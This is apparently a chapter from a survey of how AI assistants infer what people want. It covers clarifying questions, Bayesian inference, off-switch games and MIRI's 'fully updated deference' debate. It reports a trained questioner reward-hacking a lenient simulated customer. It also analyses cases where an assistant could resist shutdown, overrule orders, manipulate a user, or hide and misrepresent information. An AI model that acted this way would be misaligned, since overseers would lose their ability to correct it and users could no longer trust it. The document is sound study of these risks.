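REVOIR can also miscalculate the value of asking a question, because its ratings, like AssistanceZero's separately trained heads, can break the condition that the current belief equals the average of the possible later ones. Suppose it gives two possible intents weights of 60% and 40%, and every imagined user replies that she doesn't mind. That reply gives no evidence about which intent she has, but the model might change its ratings so that the weights become 80% and 20%. REVOIR would then calculate that asking raises its chance of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.8, and it would waste the user's time by asking.

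### Do language models update like Bayesians?

This condition on beliefs is called the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models for it directly in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They gave models a series of observations whose order didn't matter, then compared the models' predictions before and after the models generated further observations. A Bayesian's average prediction shouldn't change, because observations it generates itself contain no new evidence. In three experiments the models violated the property, and their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would.

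Passing this test would show less than failing it does, because a model can pass without learning anything. For example, a model that predicts a 60% chance of heads regardless of what it has seen has the martingale property. So researchers also need to test whether a model gets better at predicting a person's choices as it sees more of them.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can infer a user's preferences from her choices. In each of five rounds, a simulated user chose one of three flights, and the model had to predict her choice. Her preferences about features such as price and number of stops stayed fixed. The possible preferences were few enough for a program to compute the exact posterior over them. The program's predictions kept improving as it saw more choices, while those of ordinary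 language models improved little after the first round.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned models to copy the program's predictions, including its wrong guesses in early rounds. This worked better than training on the user's actual choices, probably because the program's guesses reflected the evidence so far. The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping. So language models can learn to update more like Bayesians, at least when they are trained on a program that does the calculation exactly, but no such program exists for the full range of human objectives.

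### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a way to train networks to approximate posteriors without such a teacher. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part proposes explanations of the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those explanations, weighted by their probability. If the data are a person's actions, an explanation can include what she wants.

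One candidate training method is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which Bengio's group developed. It builds an explanation piece by piece and learns to produce each one with a frequency that matches its posterior probability. For any two explanations, the ratio of these frequencies should equal the ratio of prior times likelihood. In the two-objective stationery example, after the person has made two paperclips, prior times likelihood is 0.162 for the paperclip-lover and 0.114 for the staple-lover, a ratio of 1.42. If a network produced each explanation half the time, its ratio would be 1, and training would correct it towards 59% for the paperclip-lover and 41% for the staple-lover.

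Unlike AssistanceZero, this method doesn't need the true objective as a label, but it needs a prior and a human model, and an error in either would lead the network towards the wrong posterior. The method also compares only explanations that come up during training, so it can't correct the omission if the network never generates the correct explanation and nobody supplies it.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system as a guardrail, which would estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the probability is too high. In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. The 2025 proposal is a research plan, and there is no trained Scientist AI to compare with current language models.

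One objection is that someone could turn a system without goals into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out its answers. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete systems that only give information, because agents are more useful and can choose what to learn from. The objection applies mainly to relying on Scientist AI in place of agents. It has less force against the guardrail, which developers could add to the agents they are already building.

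### Training a model to ask

Developers can also skip the explicit belief and train a model to ask good questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, did this for simulated customer service. A small language model watches another AI agent handle a request and can step in with a question for the customer. Its reward is:

(average log-probability of the words in the customer's true goal, given the question and answer) − (the same average without them)

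In one case, a customer wants to exchange some sneakers. Asking how she wants to pay raises the average from −3.26 to −2.62, a reward of about 0.65. Asking her to confirm what she has already said gets a reward of −0.05, and not asking gets 0.

In early training runs, the model learned to ask the customer repeatedly whether she had anything to add, because the simulated customer answered every vague question by revealing more of her instructions. This is reward hacking, but the flaw was in the simulated customer, since the questions did make the true goal more probable. Deng and colleagues switched to a stricter customer for training, who answered vague questions with replies like "No, that's all."

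Across five agents, the trained questioner raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task. The gain was modest, but the agent used in the main experiments succeeded only 18% of the time even when the customer explained everything at the start. It succeeded 15.4% of the time on vague requests and 17.8% with the questioner's help, so the questioner made up nearly all of the loss from vague requests, and most of the remaining failures had other causes.

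The method needs the customer's true goal during training, just as AssistanceZero needed the true blueprint. Its reward also includes no penalty for using the customer's time, and it weights every token in the goal equally. A long gift-card number can therefore affect the reward more than the one word that distinguishes a refund from an exchange.

In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) explicitly penalize the assistant for asking questions. The assistant can answer directly, answer several interpretations at once, or ask one question first. Its reward is accuracy, out of 100, minus a penalty for asking and a penalty for each word of the answer. The prompt includes both penalties, so the same model should behave differently when they change.

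Berant and colleagues simulate many conversations in which one model plays the user and another the assistant. A lucky guess about the user's intent can earn the highest reward in any one conversation, so training on the best conversations would teach the assistant to guess. They therefore find which course of action does best on average over all the interpretations of a request, and train only on conversations that follow it. The assistant learns what to do when it doesn't know the intent, but the training doesn't require it to keep a probability for each possible intent.

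This table shows how often three models asked a question at different prices:

| Model | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash produced more questions as the penalty for asking rose, so it evidently wasn't balancing the penalty against the benefit. The newer Gemini 3 Flash produced fewer, as it should, but gave too many long answers covering several interpretations. The trained model, which is much smaller, responded most strongly to the penalty and also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training.

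### Who plays the user?

These systems all rely on a language model to play the user, in training, planning or testing. Suh and colleagues' study, in which real people preferred an assistant trained with a more realistic simulated user, also shows where the realism matters. Suh and colleagues tested their assistants on 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist for a good response:

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied |
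|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% |
| Model told to play a user | 53.6% |
| The same, starting from a real user's first message | 56.6% |
| Model also given a personality, such as impatience | 57.7% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% |

The difference between the simplest role-player and the fine-tuned simulator was largest in creative writing, at about 13 points, and was not statistically significant in mathematics or coding. The fine-tuned simulator therefore helped most with requests with no single right answer, where the assistant has to work out what the particular user would like.

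Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against nine human volunteers, who read recorded conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The volunteers accepted 64 of the 71 answers that the simulated user had accepted, but rejected only 8 of the 18 it had rejected. The simulated user may therefore reject too many answers, which would exaggerate how many corrections a real person would make. But several of the disputed answers did conflict with the intended meaning, so the volunteers may have been too lenient.

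In another test, the simulated user dismissed a fifth of the assistant's questions. REVOIR's human model didn't account for this behavior, but REVOIR still came first or very close to it. Real users can also misunderstand a question, change their minds or give a misleading answer, and REVOIR has not been tried with any of them.

### What good behaviour shows about beliefs

An assistant could ask sensible questions and usually give people what they want without keeping probabilities over what they might want. It could instead have learned which kinds of request usually need a question. Shah makes this point about learned programs, and it applies to both of the trained questioners.

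The price experiment is a stronger test than measuring average behaviour, because the request stays the same while the best action changes. Berant and colleagues tracked individual requests as they raised the price of a question from 0 to 20. On general-knowledge questions, the trained model made 45% of the changes it should have made, and only 49% of the changes it did make were right. On questions about financial documents, the figures were 62% and 58%. The model has learned to ask less often as the price rises, which fits the smooth trend in the earlier table, but it is much less reliable at judging whether a particular answer would be worth the price.

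We know more about how REVOIR decides whether to ask, because ordinary code compares the value of asking with the value of answering. An engineer can read the weights, change them, and see whether the decision changes. But when the model writes the answer, the weights are only text in its prompt, and it could ignore them. Developers could test for this by keeping the conversation fixed, swapping the weights of two intents, and checking whether the answer changes to match.

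Even if REVOIR passed, the result would apply only to uncertainty about the intents it had listed. In these experiments, the intents were different readings of a question or tastes in breakfast. An assistant could handle those well and still have no uncertainty about whether the user would accept a side effect nobody had mentioned. It wouldn't ask about the side effect, because none of its imagined users would object to it.

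## Would good inference be enough?

An assistant that could compute the exact posterior over every objective in its prior, and plan perfectly using that posterior, would still depend on its designers for the prior and the model of the human. It might also stop accepting correction once it had learned all it could.

### One set of actions, many explanations

The human model has to describe how people make mistakes, as well as what they do when they choose well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, prove that the assistant can't learn from behaviour both what a person wants and how she makes mistakes without further assumptions. They model a person as a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns a reward into behaviour and so contains all her biases and errors. The assistant observes only behaviour, and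 many pairs of reward and planner produce the same behaviour.

In the stationery example, take someone who follows Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and prefers paperclips (θ = 0.8). Compare her with someone who prefers staples (θ = 0.2) and has β = −1, so that she tends to pick whatever is worse for her. A third person doesn't care about stationery at all and acts from habit:

| Explanation | Two paperclips | One of each | Two staples | Best batch for her |
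|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers paperclips, usually chooses well | 54% | 30% | 16% | 90 paperclips |
| Prefers staples, usually chooses badly | 54% | 30% | 16% | 90 staples |
| Wants nothing, acts from habit | 54% | 30% | 16% | Any |

Each action has the same probability under all three explanations, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative probabilities. A robot that starts out undecided between the first two will still be undecided after a million observations. Watching her in other situations doesn't help, because reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged in every situation.

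This kind of ambiguity can cause large losses. Suppose that one candidate reward makes a batch of paperclips worth +72 and a batch of staples worth −72, and another reverses the signs. If the assistant makes the wrong batch, the person gets 144 less than she would from the right one. If it makes nothing, she gets 72 less whichever reward is correct, and no option guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in general that, whatever the assistant does, its worst-case loss is at least half of the largest loss that any behaviour could cause. Observing the person doesn't improve that bound, because every reward fits what she did under some planner.

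Preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy when too many fit, fails here because the simplest ones are absurd. One such explanation starts with the shortest program that reproduces everything the person does. It adds a line that gives a reward of 1 for whatever that program does and 0 for anything else, and another that picks the action with the highest reward. This explanation fits her behaviour perfectly and is only slightly longer than the original program, but it treats every mistake as exactly what she wanted. A reasonable explanation also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes. If that takes 100 extra bits, and each bit halves the prior probability, the reasonable explanation starts out about 10^30 times less probable than the absurd one. Simplicity also can't distinguish the reasonable explanation from its mirror image, since the two differ by little more than a minus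 sign.

This part of the argument is less secure than the rest. Simplicity depends on the programming language, and the proof assumes that a person's mistakes are complicated to describe even when all her behaviour is known. If there were a short general rule for finding mistakes, the result would not hold.

People infer each other's wishes all the time, because they make assumptions that behaviour alone doesn't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. In their example, a spelling bee contestant gets a letter wrong, calls herself an idiot and blushes. We take her embarrassment as a sign that she wanted to spell the word correctly. An assistant could do the same, but only if its designers built in that interpretation or trained the assistant on human judgements that contain it.

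Even a positive β in Boltzmann rationality is a normative assumption, since it rules out people who usually choose badly. The theorem is therefore compatible with the successful experiments on inferring rewards. In one that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, researchers inferred people's tastes in restaurants together with their planning errors reasonably well, but they allowed only six kinds of planner, none of them anti-rational.

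### When the prior leaves out the truth

A designer who makes reasonable assumptions can still leave something out. Suppose the person prefers staples, which are worth 0.8 each to her, but the staple machine is across the room, and she dislikes the walk enough to take 2 off the value of any option that includes staples. Two paperclips are then worth 0.4 to her, one of each −1.0, and two staples −0.4. With β = 1, she makes two paperclips about 59% of the time and two staples about 26%.

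The robot's human model says nothing about walking. Its prior contains only people who prefer paperclips (30%) and people who prefer staples (70%), both with β = 1. Say that in every ten turns she makes two paperclips six times, two staples three times, and one of each once:

| Turns observed | Robot's probability that she prefers paperclips |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 20 | 99.8% |
| 100 | Over 99.9999999999% |

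At the start, the robot would have made 90 staples, worth 72 to her. After 20 turns, it makes 90 paperclips, worth 18, and is too confident to accept a loss of 3 to ask a question. More evidence has made its decision worse, even though its calculations are exact throughout.

Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when the truth is missing from the prior, the posterior usually concentrates, as data accumulate, on whichever hypothesis predicts the data best. But the hypothesis that best predicts someone's behaviour may describe her wishes very badly, as it does here.

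Including the true hypothesis in the prior would have fixed the problem. If the designer had given 1% of the prior to "prefers staples but dislikes the walk", its probability after 100 turns would be about 99.99%. The designer could also have noticed that something was wrong, because a paperclip-lover should make one of each about 30% of the time and this person did so only 10% of the time. The posterior doesn't reveal this mismatch. It only shows how probable the hypotheses in the prior are relative to each other, so someone has to check the predictions separately.

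The error in the human model doesn't have to be large to mislead the robot. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses a slice of cake today over exercise that will benefit her in 30 days, and she discounts the future by 5% a day. She would choose the cake even if the later benefit were worth four slices to her, because four slices in 30 days feel like 0.86 of a slice now. A robot that assumes she is perfectly rational except for a discount of 1% a day concludes that the benefit is worth less than 1.35 slices.

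In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate derive general conditions on how far behaviour may depart from an assumed human model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given limit. They conclude that very mild departures can lead to very large errors. Some mistakes are harmless, though. Suppose a person follows Boltzmann rationality and the robot only has the wrong β. With enough data and a prior that allows for rewards of any size, the robot can infer rewards that are all too large or too small by the same factor, which doesn't change the person's best plan.

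### Overruling people for their own good

An assistant that infers what someone wants will sometimes have reason to ignore her orders. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) that if a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that acts on her inferred preferences can do better for her than one that follows each order literally.

For example, suppose someone's orders match her real preference 80% of the time, and her errors are independent. She has asked for staples four times and now asks for paperclips. If the two preferences were equally likely at the start, the odds are 64 to 1 that she prefers staples, so a robot that ignores the latest order will be right about 98% of the time. But if she has changed her mind since the fourth order, and the robot's model treats her preference as fixed, the same calculation makes it ignore a correct instruction. Milli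 and colleagues also studied robots with the wrong model of a person's rationality or of what she cares about, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe what they call the darker side of this argument. An assistant that can help an irrational person by ignoring her orders may calculate that it can help her even more by taking control of what she does. It might also change what she seems to want. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 100, but the assistant could manipulate her into pursuing something very easy to provide. It assigns a 1% probability to the theory that whatever she pursues afterwards is what she really wants. If manipulation is worth 1,000 under that theory and 95 otherwise, its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 95 = 104, more than the 100 for leaving her alone, so the assistant manipulates her. An objective that valued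 her independence would change the result, but the designers would have to make sure the prior included it.

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) presents cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the assistant's reason to obey a shutdown command. This is a serious weakness in a safety mechanism, because people are most likely to need the off switch when the programmers have made a mistake. Carey argued that obedience should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on an entire prior and reward function.

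### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI argue that uncertainty about objectives can't keep an AI under human control for long, even if the AI is very good at learning. They call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer runs for the off switch. The AI takes this as strong evidence against blue paperclips, and now has to choose between guessing what people want, making a mixture, and letting the programmer switch it off.

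Suppose the right product is worth 100, the wrong one is worth 0, and people could achieve 60 on their own with the AI switched off. Guessing between red paperclips and yellow staples is worth 50 on average, and so is making half of each. If these were the AI's only alternatives to shutdown, it should allow shutdown. But it could also resist, find out which product people want, and then make it. If finding out lowers the value by 5, resisting is worth 95.

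The AI can stop deferring while it is still uncertain about human objectives. It stops when it expects that no further evidence would be worth what it takes to get. It then acts on the average of the objectives it still considers possible. Yudkowsky adds that a capable AI can foresee this point and will protect itself beforehand so that it can act later.

Designers can't easily keep an AI deferring to people by making some of its uncertainty permanent. If people's behaviour is evidence about what the AI is still uncertain about, the AI can learn the answer and stop deferring. If it isn't, letting people decide won't get a better answer than the AI's own average estimate, so the AI has no reason to defer.

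Russell replied that an AI with a sensible prior would be cautious while it learned, asking permission and continuing to observe. He pointed out that "keep observing" is an action, which the AI can announce and let people veto. He saw no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If the AI isn't sure people would allow it to keep observing, perhaps because doing so uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line, the original off-switch argument gives the AI a reason to let them decide.

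This reply can be tested on the example above, which assumes that people don't mind being resisted. Suppose instead that the AI assigns probability q to people minding a great deal, which would lower the value of resisting by 70. Resisting is then worth 95 − 70q, and the AI should accept shutdown if q is above 0.5. But if people could achieve only 30 without the AI, instead of 60, q would have to be above 0.93. The more the AI can do that people can't, the stronger its evidence that they mind must be before it will let them switch it off.

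Russell also objected that MIRI's example works only if the prior gives zero probability to everything except paperclips and staples in a few colours, which no designer should do. Yudkowsky answered that his concern extends to any learning rule anyone currently knows how to write down. He believes the AI's final average will be so far from real human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. Alexander concludes that the disagreement comes down to whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that people can't correct.

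They also disagreed about how much progress it would be to replace a list of human values with a rule for learning them. Alexander had suggested that this only moves the problem up a level, because someone still has to get the rule right. Russell compared the rule to an algorithm for finding square roots. He argued that writing one down and proving it correct is real progress, even though it doesn't contain the square root of any particular number. Yudkowsky accepted that a correct rule would almost certainly be much simpler than human values themselves. But he said that nobody has one, and that if the rule is wrong, the fact that it refers to people won't be enough to make the AI let them fix it.

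Shah is less troubled by an assistant that doesn't always obey. He notes that caring parents don't grant an angry toddler's wish that they were dead. He also expects a correctly specified assistant to be very patient about learning. If it has a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand of them on one question uses a millionth of the time, so the question is worth asking if the answer has more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the remaining time. But Shah grants that nobody knows how to specify the prior and human model correctly, and that an assistant that won't let people switch it off leaves less room for error.

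### How good is a near miss?

Russell's last reply was that the AI might not need exactly the right objective. He said that if it maximised one that gave people at least 99.9% of the value they would have got from the right one, they would probably still be far better off than they could be unaided. This is hard to dispute, because he measures the error by the outcome. Alexander instead writes of an objective that is 0.1% different from the true one, and a small difference between objectives can lead to a large difference in outcomes.

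Suppose a thousand things matter to people, and the AI's objective includes 999 of them. The AI uses up all of the thousandth to get slightly more of the others. If the total value is the sum of a thousand equal parts, people lose about 0.1%. If it is the product of the parts, so that each is essential, as breathable air is, they lose everything. Designers can't tell which case applies, because that depends on how the missing part combines with the others, and they don't know what is missing.

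Shah doubts that a slightly wrong human model would easily lead an AI to an objective that permits murder, since there is so much evidence that people don't want to be murdered. That seems right for harms people often talk about, especially if the assistant learns from what they say as well as what they do. The argument is much less reassuring for choices nobody has faced before, because someone's everyday behaviour gives very little evidence about how she would rank two very different futures for civilisation, and Boltzmann rationality wasn't designed to infer such rankings from it.

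### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

The basic off-switch result assumes that the person knows whether the action is good for her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops that assumption but keeps the other conditions favourable. Both players are perfectly rational, want the same thing, and know the rules of the game and the prior.

In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

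| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she stops the code on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, she still stops modern code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75. An optimal assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch, although the person is rational and the assistant has no wrong beliefs.

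The problem disappears if the assistant can tell her what kind of code it has written. She then stops both bad combinations, and the average rises to 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the assistant can report everything it has observed, or if it knows nothing useful that she doesn't. But giving her only some more information can make the optimal assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, it waits less often when she can see the full version number instead of just the first digit. A limited channel for messages can also reduce deference.

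Although these policies are optimal by definition, Garber and colleagues still worry about them because the payoffs may not capture everything people want. In that case, an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise the payoffs may be doing harm. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations arise outside constructed examples.

An assistant with the right objective may also limit what people see. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) start with a case where it doesn't. An assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. In the optimal solution, the assistant turns logging on so that the person can see any error. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with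 no private information never needs to hide anything.

An assistant with private information can sometimes help a person by hiding options from her. Suppose she is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other programs. If it can't send her a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. If she knows that the assistant does this, she learns more from the short list than from the full one, but if she doesn't, she may think the missing versions don't exist.

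Emmons and colleagues also find that an assistant may misrepresent options to learn what someone wants. In their example, a person chooses between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant makes one appear to have a graphics processor to find out which kind she prefers. The assistant then uses her choice when it schedules her later jobs. It wouldn't need to mislead her if the two could communicate freely.

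The human model can also give the assistant a reason to hide information. Suppose someone has to choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual tells her which is better and by how much. A summary tells her only which is better, so she values that setting at its average, 4. If she chooses according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she picks the wrong setting 13% of the time after reading the manual, mostly when the better one is worth only 1, and 2% of the time after reading the summary. Her expected value is 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant withholds the manual. Whether this would help a real person depends on whether her errors follow that formula.

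These results already assume correct inference, so a better posterior over objectives wouldn't change them. Free and reliable communication would remove many of the incentives to hide information, but Emmons and colleagues warn that communicating takes people time and effort, and that people and assistants may not always understand each other. In their experiments, the assistant's incentive to interfere with what the person saw grew stronger as it had more information that she lacked.

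### People without a single objective

Everything so far assumes that there is a θ to find, which Alexander doubts. People want different things at different times, are sometimes wrong about what they want, and may want something without wanting its consequences. They may support a policy under one name and oppose it under another. Someone who spends a day writing and deleting paragraphs while cursing the keyboard presumably doesn't want to do that. The designer has to decide which of these desires and actions count, and if the designer chooses badly, an assistant could efficiently act on that choice.

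Benavoli and colleagues address one part of this problem. Suppose someone compares two jobs. The first scores 8 for pay and 3 for free time, and the second scores 4 and 6. She has no fixed rate for trading one against the other, so neither job is better overall. If a researcher makes her choose, she may settle for the moment on some weight for pay, with the rest going to free time. She will choose the first job if the weight for pay is above 3/7. If that weight varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she will choose the first job about 76% of the time and the second about 24%.

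A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the 24% as mistakes, though she would never reverse her choice if one job were better in both respects. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such forced choices can make a perfectly rational person look irrational, and a robot with a single best guess then won't defer to her. They point out that the preference data used in RLHF usually come from forced choices.

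They propose letting people say that they can't compare two options, and having the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never worse than the alternatives. If the person makes mistakes, whether this holds depends on the case. The proposal makes inference harder, because the robot has more functions to learn, and it sometimes leaves the robot with no best action. It deals with conflicting values, but not with preferences that depend on wording or change from day to day.

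### How far better inference would help

Limited computing power partly explains some of these problems. With faster methods, designers could include the walk to the staple machine, several discount rates and many kinds of human error. Even a tiny prior probability on the truth is often enough for the assistant to learn it. Faster methods would also make it easier to check the assistant's predictions against what people do.

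More accurate inference may bring only small gains when the model is already right. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. A robot with a single best guess never deferred. Robots with three different approximations to the posterior made similar decisions, and the one that used the most computation came only slightly closer to the best decisions.

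No observation can distinguish someone who wants paperclips from someone who wants staples and always chooses badly, so more computing power won't help. It also can't supply a hypothesis that nobody thought of, unless the prior is broad enough to include it. And it doesn't preserve the assistant's reason to accept correction, which may disappear sooner with more computing power.

### Putting shutdown outside the calculation

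Designers could instead make obedience to the off switch independent of what the assistant has inferred. Simply adding a large bonus for complying with a shutdown command would not guarantee this, because the assistant would still evade shutdown whenever it could gain more by continuing to work. If the bonus is 100 and evading shutdown would let the assistant gain 40 on each remaining task, it would comply with two tasks left but evade with three, because 120 is more than 100. An infinite bonus would make all compliant plans equally good, so the assistant could no longer choose between them.

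Benavoli and colleagues suggest that the robot first compare plans by whether they comply with the shutdown command, and consider how well they serve the person's other preferences only to break ties. No number of completed tasks can then outweigh a refusal to shut down, whatever the robot believes about her objectives. This addresses fully updated deference, since the priority on shutdown doesn't depend on the robot being uncertain.

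Absolute priority works for shutdown because the instruction is clear and its consequences are fairly easy to prepare for. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that other absolute rules are harder to apply. Driving a car always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to fetch coffee by car. In their game, the robot chooses after the person has given her instruction, so the result doesn't show that the robot would let her reach the button. And if the robot is a trained network, its developers still have to make sure that the network learned to rank plans this way.

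## What can be used in systems deployed now?

An assistant that gives shutdown absolute priority still has to work out what the person wants in ordinary requests, such as which milk to pour. Whether representing its uncertainty explicitly helps with that depends a good deal on the task.

A system that infers a person's goals is easiest to use when the possible goals are few enough to list, or when they split into parts that the system can track and score separately, like the blocks in Minecraft. It also helps if answering a question takes the person little time compared with what she would lose from a wrong guess, and if she can undo what the system does. The last two conditions are that the designers have tested their human model on real people and have checked the system's probabilities on the kind of decision it will face. These conditions can partly make up for each other. Rough probabilities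 are good enough when every mistake is easy to reverse, and a job with a few irreversible steps may still be suitable if the system asks about each of them.

Designers need to test the human model more than once. Suh and colleagues describe role-playing simulators as too cooperative and too tidy, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Their better simulator learned from conversations that people had with two OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Users of other assistants may behave differently, so Suh and colleagues built a second simulator from a different period and different assistants, and reserved it for testing. Similarly, when a company changes its product, its own users may start to behave differently from the model.

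A system that is well calibrated on average can also be overconfident in the cases that matter. Suppose a system handles 1,000 requests and reports 97.5% confidence in each. It is right on 99% of the 950 simple ones and on 70% of the 50 that involve deleting something. Overall it is right 97.55% of the time, which almost exactly matches its reported confidence, but it is wrong on 30% of deletions, twelve times the 2.5% that its confidence implies. Designers should check calibration separately for each kind of action. They should also audit a random sample of the actions the system took without asking, because people don't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

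### A home robot with a few tasks

Suppose a robot makes breakfast, loads the dishwasher and puts the laundry away, and is uncertain about the household's preferences on each task. With twelve choices and three options for each, there are 531,441 possible combinations. If the robot treats the choices separately, it needs only 36 probabilities, and exact inference is easily feasible.

The robot should guess when the person can easily fix a mistake, and ask when she can't, for example before it washes a wool jumper on a hot cycle. But guessing works only if she speaks up. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she wants oat milk, and the wrong milk wastes two minutes of her time. If she is too polite to complain, the robot may pour the wrong milk every morning, and the expected loss over 30 breakfasts is 18 minutes. A one-minute question on the first day would have prevented this. Designers need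 to know how often people correct a robot, and they can't learn that from simulated people.

REVOIR's good breakfast results came from simulated users who left every physical action to the robot. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave it to future work to study settings where both the user and the robot act. In a real kitchen, the person also moves the cups, which gives the robot more evidence and more chances to misread it.

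The method stops helping when the relevant preference, such as a visitor's nut allergy, isn't on the list. Designers can add a catch-all hypothesis, "she wants something else", but it has to make predictions too. In the earlier example of the distant staple machine, a catch-all that treats all three options as equally likely would predict 100 turns of her behaviour about 570 times worse than the false hypothesis that she prefers paperclips, so the robot would keep the false hypothesis. For allergies, heat and sharp objects, a fixed rule is safer than a longer list of preferences.

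### A coding agent with an ambiguous request

A developer asks a coding agent to delete the old test accounts from a database. "Old" could mean accounts that nobody has used for a year, or accounts from before the last redesign. Here the uncertain quantity is which meaning she has in mind. If a question takes two minutes of her time, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the time that a wrong guess would waste, comes to more than two minutes:

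| Where the agent works | Time lost to a wrong guess | Ask if the chance of a wrong guess is above | Correct guesses in a row needed to check this |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy | 10 minutes | 20% | 14 |
| The live database, with a fresh backup | 1 hour | 3.3% | 89 |
| The live database, with no backup | 40 hours | 0.08% | About 3,600 |

The last column shows how many correct guesses in a row on similar requests would establish, with 95% confidence, that the agent's error rate is below the threshold. A team could collect 14 or even 89 correct guesses fairly quickly, but it will probably never see 3,600 similar deletions without a backup. So for the bottom row, nobody can check whether the agent's probability is accurate enough to act on, and a fixed policy of making a backup first or asking every time makes more sense. When it works on a separate copy, the agent can act on the more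 likely meaning and tell the developer what it assumed.

Sometimes the agent is unsure what would count as success. A developer who asks it to make the tests pass almost certainly wants working code, so an agent that can't find a real fix should tell her instead of writing code that passes the tests without fixing the problem. Listing possible intents helps in cases like this, but it doesn't help the agent find a security hole that neither of them has noticed, because the developer would object to the hole under every intent on the list.

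The better simulator made no significant difference on coding in the tests by Suh and colleagues. But their benchmark scored a single written reply to a conversation, so the result is little evidence that a realistic human model matters less for an agent that has to decide whether to modify a live database.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic deal with ambiguity by publishing written instructions and training their models to follow them. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) limits an agent to a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with the user. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much money, time or data access it may use, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI wants agents to record the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for permitted tools, a deadline and a maximum cost. Every scope also needs a timer,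 and when it runs out the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope.

In one example, a user asks an assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. The assistant first sends back a short plan with a budget of $4,000, non-stop flights and a 24-hour limit for making the reservations, and asks for corrections. This is efficient because the user can correct any of the plan's assumptions in one reply. If the plan rests on five independent assumptions and each has a 90% chance of being right, there is only a 59% chance that all five are. Combining questions also helps a planner that looks only one question ahead. In the earlier meeting example, such a planner calculated no benefit from asking about the day and the room separately, but a single message that settled both for a penalty of 1 would be worth 9, compared with 6 for leaving the booking to the user.

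OpenAI also wants agents to make back-ups and try dry runs before irreversible steps. If a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. When it can't determine what the user prefers, it should choose assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible cases, which resembles a pessimistic reward rule stated in words. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

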